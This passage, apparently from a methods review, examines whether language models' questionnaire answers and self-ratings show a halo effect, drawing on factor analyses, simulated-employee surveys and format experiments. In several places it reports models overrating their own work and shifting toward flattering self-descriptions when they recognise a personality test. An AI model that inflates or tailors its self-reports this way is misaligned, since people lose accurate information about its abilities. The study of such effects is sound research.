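All 45 questionnaires were written for people, but a broad dimension can also appear in items written for models. Contreras found a broad "good assistant" factor in such items, although another factor, guardedness, was almost unrelated to the rest.

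### Human trait structure in models' answers

A questionnaire that separates traits in people may not separate them in models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the example of an item with a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in people, so the trait explains 36% (0.60²) of the variance in their answers. In models, the loading might be different, or the answers might depend on other dimensions instead. If models' answers did have the same structure as people's, a general impression would at least not have erased the differences between traits.

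In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared how 365 people and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) answered two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 measures six personality traits with ten items each, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on psychopathy, entitlement and cruelty. The researchers ran each model about 400 times and made the runs differ by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

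Peereboom and colleagues could not run a factor analysis on GPT-4 Turbo's answers because the model answered some items identically in every run. For the dark traits, the answers of the other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, correlated too little to justify looking for common factors. On the HEXACO-60, the six-trait model fitted people's answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it produced impossible correlations above 1 between traits, and for GPT-4 the calculation had no solution. An analysis that did not assume the six traits suggested five factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven each for GPT-4 and people.

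Each analysis compared runs of a single model, so it could not detect an impression, or a trait, that was the same in every run. The absence of a dominant general factor, which a single impression would be expected to produce, therefore does not rule out a halo effect. The failure to find human traits is not surprising for the same reason. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treat each model as one individual and leave out alpha and factor analysis, because it is unclear what would count as a proper sample of individuals.

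Models distinguish between traits better when they describe other people than when they answer questionnaires about themselves. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) had models describe people with trait words and recovered five factors similar to the Big Five, which explained 74.3% of the variance.

A human-like structure can also come from how the researchers set up the study. In *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), a small model answered for simulated people whose trait values the researchers supplied. On 20 items kept out of training, the factors were fairly similar to the human ones, averaging 0.85 on an index where 1 means identical loadings. The correlations among the traits matched the human pattern even more closely (r = 0.95), partly because the researchers had built the human correlations into the trait values.

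### Models answering as simulated employees

Market researchers and social scientists often use models to answer surveys in place of people, giving them a short profile of the person to simulate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had completed a survey in 2020. The survey's 68 items came from four questionnaires, on work performance, attitudes towards organisational change, engagement with change and engagement with work, each with three subscales. The models received profiles of 100 of the employees, including age, role, education and how much change their organisation was going through, and answered all the items in a single reply.

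Each profile contains only eleven facts, so the model has to invent most of the employee's attitudes. If the profile suggests a committed employee, the model may give that employee favorable answers to every question. This would be a halo effect in how the model portrays a character, regardless of its impression of itself.

In the Lithuanian survey, forward and reverse items correlated negatively for all 31 models the researchers checked, as they do in people. This does not contradict Meyer and colleagues' result, because the correlations here are across simulated employees instead of across models, so they are unaffected if a model chooses higher numbers for everyone. On average, the models also tended to agree only slightly more than the human employees did, by 0.24 of a human standard deviation.

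#### Subscales that merge

To check discriminant validity, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated the ratio of correlations between items from different subscales to correlations between items from the same subscale. Researchers conventionally conclude that two subscales are not distinct if this ratio exceeds 0.85. It did so for 4 of 12 pairs of subscales (33%) in real employees' answers and for an average of 67% of pairs in the models' answers. A general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variance in the models' answers than in the employees', depending on the questionnaire. The researchers concluded that models move distinct scales "towards a single evaluative axis".

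A second audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), extended the comparison to 47 models that write out their answers. It used the same employees, and 36 of the 47 sets of answers came from the first audit, so it is not an independent replication. After reversing the reverse-keyed items, the researchers obtained the following figures.

| Measure | All 263 employees | The 100 employees simulated | Median of 47 models |
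|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between items | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| First dimension's share of the variance | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Median alpha of the subscales | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Average correlation within subscales minus that between them | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The 100 simulated employees are the fairer comparison, because the first dimension tends to look larger in a small sample. The models' average correlation is 0.11 higher than theirs, instead of 0.14 higher. Of the 47 models, 42 had a higher average correlation than these employees. The employees' answers are also self-ratings and contain some halo, so these figures measure how much more strongly the models' answers correlate than people's do, not the total halo in the models' answers.

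#### Less variation or more halo?

Models might produce higher correlations simply because their answers contain fewer of the small inconsistencies that people show from item to item. In the first audit, a simulated employee's answers varied much less across items than a real employee's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points instead of 1.19. Suppose that items share 25% of their variance and that the remaining 75% is specific to each item. If the specific part falls from 0.75 to 0.45, the correlation rises to

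$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.45} \approx 0.36,$$

which is the median for the models, without any stronger general impression.

But such a change would raise all the correlations by the same factor. The gap between correlations within and between subscales would then grow from 0.15 to about 0.21, but in the models it was only 0.17. The difference between 0.21 and 0.17 is small, and the ratio used to test discriminant validity is better evidence. A similar fall in every item's specific variance would leave this ratio unchanged, because it would raise the top and bottom by the same factor. Yet the ratio exceeded the limit for twice as many pairs of subscales in the models as in the employees. The subscales therefore seem to have partly merged, and more uniform answers alone cannot explain this.

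The evidence that the common direction is evaluative is weaker, because neither general-factor shares nor correlations between items measure how favourable the items sound. Some of the common direction reflects real connections, so a simulated manager who answers more favourably about everything is partly accurate. In the employee data, managers reported more positive attitudes to change, more engagement and better performance on tasks beyond their core duties than other employees did. Changing the role in an employee's profile moved the models' answers in the same direction and by about as much as the actual difference between managers and other employees (0.49 against 0.46 human standard deviations).

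#### Copying or one overall portrait

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė offer two hypotheses to explain the merging. A model may form a single idea of the person, such as "hardworking", and answer every subscale from it, which would be a halo effect. Or it may choose a number early in its reply, such as 4 for positive statements, and copy it for similar items. The first audit examined the structure of the answers only when all the items appeared together, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

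Earlier answers affect how strongly later ones agree with them. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained language models on two large social surveys. A model that answered each item separately reproduced how often people chose each option but not how their answers correlated. On new items from a European survey of values, its alphas differed from the human ones by 0.36 on average. A model that was given its earlier answers reduced this difference to 0.08, though it was less accurate about how often people chose each option. Asking each item separately can therefore make simulated people too inconsistent, because only the profile connects their answers.

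The second audit of Lithuanian employees included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. They provide a partial test of copying because an item's probabilities seem to depend very little on the other items in the request. When the researchers split one model's request into three, 98% of its rounded answers stayed the same.

The average answer implied by the probabilities still followed one main direction, which accounted for 52% to 85% of the variance, depending on the model. Copying can't easily explain this, so each profile seems to set a general level for the simulated employee's answers. Rounding the answers to whole numbers added variation specific to each item, which reduced the share to between 24% and 49%. A halo effect could plausibly produce a general level, but the level may also reflect how little the profile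 contains. Each profile gives only eleven facts about an employee's background and workplace, so a model has little reason to predict that the employee is enthusiastic about work but poor at planning it.

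## Models' ratings of their own performance on tasks

A model that has just attempted a task has more information to base its ratings on than one that simulates an employee from a short profile. It could rate its understanding of the question as high, the task as difficult and its confidence in the answer as low, or it could base all three ratings on a single judgement of how the attempt went.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected 12 models' ratings of their own performance on 38 tasks. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to proprietary ones such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The tasks covered eight domains, including coding, mathematics and understanding people. Standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of tests, and hard tasks from tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions.

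After answering each question, the model described what it felt and then gave four ratings of competence (effort, understanding, ability and confidence) and three of feeling (pleasantness, goals and self-esteem). Confidence came last so that it could not influence the other ratings. A high number is favourable on every scale except effort, which works much like a reverse-keyed item because a question that is easy for the model should get a low effort rating.

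### One factor or two

The researchers ran a separate factor analysis for each model and kept only the factors that explained more variance than factors from random data.

| Pattern | Models | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and feeling on separate factors | GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 30B Instruct | True halo or an impression within each group of ratings |
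| All seven on one factor, with effort reversed | Qwen 3 30B Reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B | True halo or one general impression |
| All seven on one factor, with effort not reversed | Both versions of Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B | Directional response bias, or an impression in which effort is a virtue |

The two versions of Qwen 3 30B are the same size but gave different results, so small size can't fully explain the single factor. In the smallest models, the most likely cause is a tendency to choose high or low numbers, as in many of the small models that Meyer and colleagues studied. A favourable impression should raise the ability rating but lower the effort rating, unless the model treats effort as praiseworthy.

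Finding two factors doesn't rule out a general impression, because the analysis allowed them to correlate. The competence ratings unsurprisingly share a factor, since "How well would you rate your ability to solve the given task?" is nearly the same question as the one about confidence.

### Separate information about failure

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that none of the seven ratings predicted failure best on every type of task, and that averaging them did not improve the prediction. If the ratings were noisy copies of one evaluation, the least noisy one should have predicted best on every type of task, and averaging should have helped by cancelling out some of the noise.

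The researchers measured how well each rating predicted correctness using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Which rating predicted best depended on the task, as these figures for all models together show.

| Knowledge the task requires | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
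|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural (how to do something) | 0.681 | 0.769 | Effort, 0.769 |
| Conceptual | 0.642 | 0.698 | Effort, 0.698 |
| Factual | 0.825 | 0.683 | Ability, 0.856 |

Effort ratings predicted failure better than confidence ratings did on procedural tasks, but much worse on factual ones. This is hard to explain if both ratings reflect only the same evaluation plus a constant amount of noise. It makes sense if effort ratings reflect how much work a problem required, since a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one.

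Within individual models, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the difficulty level and whether the model was proprietary. This somewhat overstates the practical gain, because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Across 17 task categories, always using effort instead of confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.664 to only 0.682. Choosing the best rating for each category raised it to 0.710.

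Averaging all seven ratings predicted correctness less well than confidence alone, lowering AUROC by 0.12 on standard tasks and 0.11 on hard ones for the three proprietary models, and by 0.07 and 0.10 for the nine open models. The ratings of pleasantness, goals and self-esteem had little relation to correctness, so they diluted the useful ones. Gradient boosting, which learns from marked answers how to combine the ratings, raised AUROC by 0.05 and 0.11 for the proprietary models and by 0.11 and 0.17 for the open ones.

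These gains are good evidence that the ratings don't all reflect a single impression, but they don't show that each rating measures what its name suggests. A learned method could use a pattern such as high effort and low pleasantness to recognise a type of task on which the model often fails. The gains are also smaller against a stronger comparison. Logistic regression, a simpler way to combine all seven ratings, improved on the best single rating by 0.004 to 0.059, depending on the type of task.

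#### A favourable tilt

Effort ratings may also have an advantage because models use more of the scale. Models gave the maximum confidence rating of 10 in 37.3% of cases, and these ratings can't be used to distinguish one answer from another. They gave the equivalent effort rating, a 1, in only 6.0% of cases. One possible reason for the difference is evaluative loading, since admitting to hard work sounds less damaging than admitting to a probable mistake.

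Other studies also find that models rate their performance too favourably. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks, although most predicted success better than chance. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The four figures, which should add up to 100%, added up to roughly 135% to 243% when the prompt presented the answers as the user's, and to 198% to 315% when it presented them as the model's own. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this difference, which is evidence that models favour their own work. However, a bias that is equal for every question would not make ratings correlate across questions.

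### Together or one at a time

The model gave all seven ratings in one reply, so it could have copied from one to the next. To check this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had four models answer a representative subset of the standard tasks again, giving only one rating per prompt. They compared the two sets of ratings with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the sets are identical and falls if they differ in level or order. The correlation ranged from 0.75 for GPT 5.2 mini's pleasantness ratings to 0.97 for Claude's ability ratings. For the four competence ratings, it was at least 0.88.

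The researchers conclude that asking for all the ratings together does not confound them. Their result shows that the level of each rating is stable, but a halo effect concerns the correlations between ratings, which they did not compare in this check. These correlations can change considerably while each rating stays almost the same.

Suppose that ability and confidence ratings are uncorrelated when a model gives them separately, and that both have a variance of 1. When it gives them together, the ability rating $a$ stays the same, but the confidence rating changes from $c$ to

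$$c' = 0.9\,c + 0.44\,a.$$

The new rating's correlation with ability has risen from 0 to 0.44, even though its variance is still about 1 and its agreement with the separate confidence rating is high, at 0.9. An agreement of 0.97 would still allow a rise to 0.24.

A better test would compare the correlations between the separate ratings with those between the joint ratings. However, the model solved the question again for every separate rating, so a lower correlation could mean that the attempts differed, not that the model had stopped copying. A cleaner design would keep one answer, show it with the question in seven fresh contexts, and request one rating in each.

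#### One stored evaluation

Even separate ratings of an answer could all draw on one evaluation of it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility for confidence ratings, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found that the network's activity at the line break just after the answer contained a signal related to confidence, before the model had processed the request for a rating. The model then retrieved this signal when it gave its confidence.

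In one experiment, researchers took the model's activity at that line break on a question it was unsure about and inserted it at the same point on a question it was confident about. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activity between two confident cases did not have this effect. Other interventions at the line break only partly changed or restored confidence, so the signal stored there is probably not the only source of the model's stated confidence.

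Kumaran and colleagues studied only confidence, but the same experiment could test for a general impression. Researchers could insert the activity from an unsure case and then ask the model to rate ability, understanding or pleasantness. All these ratings should become less favourable if the signal is a general evaluation, but the pleasantness rating should change much less if the signal concerns only the probability of being right.

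### Difficulty as a source of true halo

Hard questions should lower a model's ability, understanding and confidence and raise its effort. A model that rated all four perfectly would therefore produce strongly correlated ratings without any halo effect, and factor analysis could put them on one factor.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' data suggest that real differences in performance account for much of the agreement between scales in the stronger models. Across the hard tasks, GPT 5.2 mini's average ratings of understanding, ability and confidence correlated with its accuracy at 0.87, 0.82 and 0.88, and its effort ratings at −0.93. On tasks where it did badly, it tended to rate its understanding, ability and confidence lower and its effort higher, as it should have.

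True halo is a less likely explanation for some of the smallest models. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B Instruct, average ratings of understanding, ability and confidence on the standard tasks did not correlate significantly with accuracy (−0.12 to 0.21), so real success does not explain the factor these ratings shared. Effort ratings did correlate with accuracy (−0.62 and −0.45), so even these models' ratings contained some specific information.

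The researchers also checked whether the self-ratings only reflect how hard a question looks. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate each question's difficulty for a language model and for a college graduate. They then took a statistical model that predicts correctness from either the lengths of the prompt and response or the two difficulty ratings, and added one self-rating to it. The table gives the resulting improvement in McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit.

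| Self-rating added | Standard tasks, after length | Standard tasks, after difficulty | Hard tasks, after length | Hard tasks, after difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| Ability | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Confidence | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.010 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise that the competence ratings mostly remained significant predictors after controlling for difficulty. But their contribution became 6 to 14 times smaller, and effort no longer predicted failure better than confidence did. Another model can therefore get most of the self-ratings' information about failure from the question alone. Effort may have been the better predictor mainly because it follows difficulty more closely.

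### Testing for excess correlation

These analyses relate each rating to correctness. A test for halo has to ask whether the ratings still correlate with each other once difficulty and correctness are constant. For ability $A$, confidence $C$ and difficulty $D$, the partial correlation is

$$r_{AC\cdot D} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AD}\,r_{CD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AD}^2)(1-r_{CD}^2)}}.$$

If the two ratings correlate at 0.70 with each other and each correlates at −0.60 with difficulty, their correlation with difficulty held constant is (0.70 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.53. A researcher can also hold correctness constant by doing the calculation separately for right and wrong answers.

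A remaining correlation of 0.53 would not all be illusory halo, because no measure of difficulty is perfect. If real difficulty were the only thing the ratings shared, and each correlated with it at −0.7, the ratings would correlate with each other at 0.49. If the researcher's measure of difficulty correlated with real difficulty at only 0.7, controlling for it would still leave a correlation of 0.33 between the ratings, none of it due to halo.

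Comparing repeated attempts at the same question avoids this problem because the question's difficulty stays the same. A researcher could have a model answer one question 50 times, separate the correct attempts from the wrong ones, and calculate the correlations within each group. Repeating this for many questions and averaging the results would give a stable estimate. Some real differences between attempts would remain, because one wrong answer may be nearly right and another far off, but they would be much smaller than the differences between questions.

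Ratings of ability and confidence should still correlate after these controls because their meanings overlap. Understanding and pleasantness overlap much less, so a strong remaining correlation between them would be better evidence of a general impression. If effort ratings rose along with both, response bias would be a more likely cause.

### Real skills across benchmarks

A different kind of true halo arises when researchers compare models instead of questions. Models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too. If many models rate their general skill at each, and the two ratings correlate at 0.8 across models, the correlation could reflect this real link between the skills instead of a halo effect.

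Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from earlier work. Some skills may be much less closely related. In a small sample, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic knowledge.

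Inaccurate self-ratings, like inaccurate supervisors' ratings, should correlate with each other less strongly than the skills themselves do. If the skills correlate at 0.79 and each self-rating correlates at 0.7 with the skill it measures, a correlation between self-ratings above about 0.39 would suggest a halo effect.

Part of the real correlation arises because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Zhu reports that the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after a correction for scale. In Zhu's own data, correcting for release date reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no reduction. Comparing self-ratings among models of similar size and age would therefore probably make an illusory halo easier to detect.

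Measures that share a strong general factor can also contain specific information. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other 11 benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variance, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The advantage was small and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it is a reason not to discard specific self-ratings just because they correlate strongly with each other.

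### Self-ratings by subject

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, had 18 models estimate their accuracy in 20 academic subjects without seeing any record of their past answers. They separated two errors that an overall score would mix. If $\hat p_d$ is the estimate for subject $d$ and $p_d$ is the actual accuracy, the overall bias and the shape error are

$$b = \bar{\hat p} - \bar p, \qquad e_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_d \bigl|(\hat p_d - \bar{\hat p}) - (p_d - \bar p)\bigr|,$$

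where the bars denote averages over the $n$ subjects. A general impression that is too favourable or unfavourable would appear in $b$. The shape error measures how badly the model judges its relative strengths and weaknesses.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% of the questions correctly but underestimated its accuracy by an average of 68 percentage points. Its shape error was only 0.10, compared with 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, which overestimated its accuracy by 25 points. A model that does well in nearly every subject would get a low shape error even if it gave the same estimate for all of them, so DeepSeek's low error doesn't prove that it gave lower estimates for its weak subjects.

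Yin and colleagues calculated these errors from sessions of 50 questions, with only two or three questions per subject. Even a model with perfectly accurate self-ratings would therefore have a sizeable shape error. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), the profiles of individual models were also too unreliable to interpret, although across 33 models, confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science.

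Predicting new answers is a better test of specific self-knowledge. Yin and colleagues used four questions per subject to predict performance on the next four, in six configurations. The models' estimates for each subject predicted better than a single overall accuracy figure in only one configuration. But even the actual results on the first four questions predicted better than that figure in only two, so the test was probably too small to detect specific self-knowledge even if the models had it.

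## Experiments that change how the questions are asked

Unlike a correlation, an experiment can rule out real links between the attributes as an explanation. If researchers give one model the same items twice and change only the format, any systematic difference in the answers comes from the format.

The formula for a single answer makes this more exact. Take a forward-keyed item $F$ that sounds good and a reverse-keyed item $R$ that sounds bad. Suppose a new format changes the general impression by $\Delta g$ and the response bias by $\Delta b$ but leaves the trait alone. The answers then change by

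$$\Delta F = \Delta g + \Delta b, \qquad \Delta R = -\Delta g + \Delta b,$$

and half the difference between these changes is $\Delta g$. The trait drops out because it is the same in both formats.

An impression that is equally strong in both formats also cancels out, so the experiment measures how much the format changes the impression, not how large the impression is. The change $\Delta g$ can still include socially desirable responding.

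### One question or twenty

An early experiment of this kind appears in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes and started a new session for each batch. GPT-4 described itself much more favourably when it saw 20 items at once than when it saw each item alone.

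| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Size of change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average change of 1.20 standard deviations would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. All five traits moved in the desirable direction, as they would if a single evaluation had become more favourable.

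Other models' scores shifted too, but by very different amounts. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, the average change was 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Asking ten items together raises GPT-4's scores on desirable traits by almost 0.9 standard deviations more than Llama 2's, so the format alone can make desirable traits correlate across models.

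#### Copying or recognising the test

GPT-4's answers probably shifted when it saw several items at once because the other items revealed that it was taking a personality test, rather than because it copied its earlier answers. When the prompt named the survey and showed only one item, its answers shifted about as much as they did with five items at a time, although it had no earlier answers to copy. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could also identify five randomly chosen items as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

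Naming the survey gives a model no new evidence about its own merits, so the shift is easier to explain as socially desirable responding than as a change in the model's general impression of itself. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggested that models learn this behaviour from their training data and from training on human feedback, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

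Response bias explains at most part of the shift. Salecha and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire in two versions, one with all items forward-keyed and one with all items reverse-keyed. GPT-4's average change was 0.76 points in the forward version and 0.37 in the reverse one. Any response bias should add to one figure and subtract equally from the other, so their mean, about 0.57 points, estimates the shift without it. But the original questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should then have produced a change between 0.37 and 0.76, and the actual change was 0.82. The negations in the reverse-keyed version may have weakened the effect, in which case 0.57 is too low.

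Paraphrasing the items did not remove the shift, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4 having memorised their exact wording.

#### Health questionnaires

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) compared joint and separate presentation in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. The models answered as a random member of the public, so the experiment concerns how they portray a person rather than themselves. They completed questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle 100 times in each format.

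In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more desirable when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. In the two exceptions, both about alcohol, GPT-4o's score hardly changed and GPT-4o mini's rose from 2.5 to 5.2, indicating more drinking. A single favourable impression of the imaginary person would not explain that rise.

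O'Malley treats the general pattern as possible social desirability bias but acknowledges that a longer prompt may have other effects, such as steering the model towards clinical language. Presenting the questions together may also make the answers more accurate. The general population averages about 3 on the depression questionnaire, so a score of 5.6 is much more realistic than 17.5. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the joint answers were closer to the published population average than the separate ones. When "feeling down" appears by itself, a model may answer as if the imaginary person has a problem, whereas the full questionnaire resembles a routine screening that most people pass.

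Kreutner and colleagues also found that joint presentation can make simulated answers more realistic. They had ten models answer 16 questions about feelings towards social groups, on a scale from 0 to 100, as 7,530 participants in an American survey. They then measured how far the distribution of answers in each subgroup was from the human one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance fell from 14.7 points with separate questions to 13.6 with all the questions in one prompt, but for Gemma 3 4B it rose from 16.4 to 17.6. Kreutner and colleagues recommend joint presentation as the default for this kind of simulation, provided that researchers check it for their own model and task. A closer match doesn't rule out halo, because answers can match the human distribution on every question and still correlate too strongly with each other.

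### Question order

If early answers influence later ones, changing the order of the questions should change the results. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, put personality questionnaires into 250 random orders and asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, with the temperature set to 0 to minimise random variation. Answers to the same question varied less in larger models, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers had standard deviations above 0.3 on a 5-point scale. Rewriting the items to suit language models did not make the answers more stable.

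Salecha and colleagues, by contrast, found that random order had little effect. The two results are compatible because they measured the average shift towards desirable answers, while Tosato's team measured how much individual answers varied around their average. Different orders can raise an answer in one run and lower it in the next without changing the average.

This instability produces a halo only if the answers move together. Suppose each answer on a nine-item scale has a standard deviation of 0.3 across question orders. If the answers vary independently, the standard deviation of the scale score is $0.3/\sqrt{9} = 0.1$. If the opening questions set a favourable or unfavourable tone that affects all nine answers equally, the standard deviation remains 0.3. To look for a halo across traits, a researcher could test whether the orders that raise a model's conscientiousness score also raise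 its agreeableness score.

#### Measuring how much the second answer copies the first

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) illustrates order effects in people with a 1997 Gallup poll. When Gallup asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% of respondents called him honest and trustworthy, and 60% then said the same of Al Gore. When it asked about Gore first, 68% called Gore honest and trustworthy, and 57% then said the same of Clinton. Each man's rating moved towards the other's when his name came second.

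One of the mechanisms that Kang analyses is simple copying. With probability $r$, the respondent repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question independently. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who would say yes to each question when it comes first, the share who say yes to the second question changes by

$$r\,(p_1 - p_2).$$

Gore's rating fell by 0.08 when the question about him came second. Dividing −0.08 by 0.50 − 0.68 = −0.18 gives an $r$ of about 0.44, and the same calculation for Clinton gives 0.39. Copying at about this rate would leave 29% of respondents giving different answers about the two men, but only about 22% did. Something else probably also linked the answers, such as a general opinion of the administration in which both men served. Copying also doesn't explain order effects in people generally. Kang cites research on many surveys in which the size of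 the effect was almost unrelated to the difference between the two questions' ratings (a correlation of 0.04).

The same calculation could in principle separate copying from other causes when a language model rates its honesty and then its patience. Kang's pilot with Qwen3 4B shows a practical obstacle. When the model evaluated the items directly, it gave nearly all the probability to one answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and such probabilities can't show a gradual influence of one answer on another. Changing which label stood for "yes" also altered some of the results.

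The order of the answer options can matter even more. Kreutner and colleagues summarise earlier work in which Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. To measure the effect of question order, researchers therefore need to vary the options and their labels separately.

### Honest answers and flattering ones

Researchers can tell a model to make a good impression rather than wait for it to recognise a test. Kensuke Okada, Yui Furukawa and Kyosuke Bunji did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, using nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. The models answered as 50 invented people whose Big Five traits the prompt specified. One instruction asked for complete honesty, and the other asked the respondent to appear "in the best possible light".

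The researchers estimated trait scores with item response theory, a family of statistical models that gives more weight to items that distinguish better between high and low levels of a trait. For each invented person $i$, they subtracted the honest score from the flattering one to get a change $\Delta_i$. They then divided the average change by its standard deviation across the 50 people:

$$d_z = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\operatorname{SD}(\Delta)}.$$

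They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive value always means a more desirable score. An average change of 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a $d_z$ of 2, and so does an average change of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Because $d_z$ depends on how consistent the change is as well as how large, it can't be compared with the effects that Salecha and colleagues report in human standard deviations.

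When the models rated each of 60 statements on an ordinary 7-point scale, the effect was positive and statistically significant for every trait in every model (45 cases). The researchers describe this as a general shift towards desirable answers, not a change in particular traits. An instruction can thus easily produce a pattern like a favourable halo, but the result doesn't show how much of that pattern was already present in the honest answers. A model that flattered the invented person under both instructions would show only a small change.

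#### Choosing between equally desirable statements

Okada and colleagues then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs and had the models indicate which statement in each pair was more accurate, and by how much. The statements in each pair covered different traits but were about equally desirable. For example, "Get chores done right away" (conscientiousness) and "Make friends easily" (extraversion) both scored 8.07 out of 9 for desirability. The largest difference within a pair was 0.18. The desirability ratings came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings of 100 trait adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

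The reason for matching is clear from the formula for a single answer. Apart from noise and any preference for one side, the choice between a left statement $L$ and a right statement $R$ depends on

$$(k_R t_R + e_R g) - (k_L t_L + e_L g) = k_R t_R - k_L t_L + (e_R - e_L)\,g.$$

If both statements sound equally good, $e_R = e_L$ and the last term is zero, so neither a general impression nor a tendency to favor answers that look good affects the choice.

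With the pairs, only 4 of the 45 effects remained statistically significant, although some models still showed a noticeable shift. To measure accuracy, the researchers correlated the estimated traits with the values they had given the invented people. These correlations were often lower with the pairs than with ordinary ratings, but most were still 0.50 or above. Some of the loss in accuracy may have occurred because the pairs supplied only 30 answers instead of 60.

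The format also removes much of the information about a respondent's overall level, whether that level comes from a flattering impression or from real merit. In all 30 pairs, either both statements describe the more desirable end of their traits or both describe the less desirable end. A person who is high on all five desirable traits could therefore make almost the same choices as one who is low on all five, because neither has a relative strength. Differences in how strongly the statements reflect their traits preserve some information about overall level.

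The accuracy check might not reveal this loss. The researchers gave the invented people's traits the correlations found in human studies, which average about 0.31 once neuroticism is reversed. With these correlations, a test that measured each person's relative strengths perfectly but missed their overall level entirely would still correlate at about 0.74 with the correct trait values. The pairs can barely detect an equal rise in all five traits, which also helps explain why the effect of the flattering instruction shrank so much.

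### Planting a halo

Nisbett and Wilson changed the impression itself by having the same instructor act warmly or coldly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a comparable test for language models. The model gives a rating in a management scenario under two versions of the same prompt, a control and a treatment that adds a good or bad attribute irrelevant to the rating. Any systematic difference between the two ratings measures the attribute's influence.

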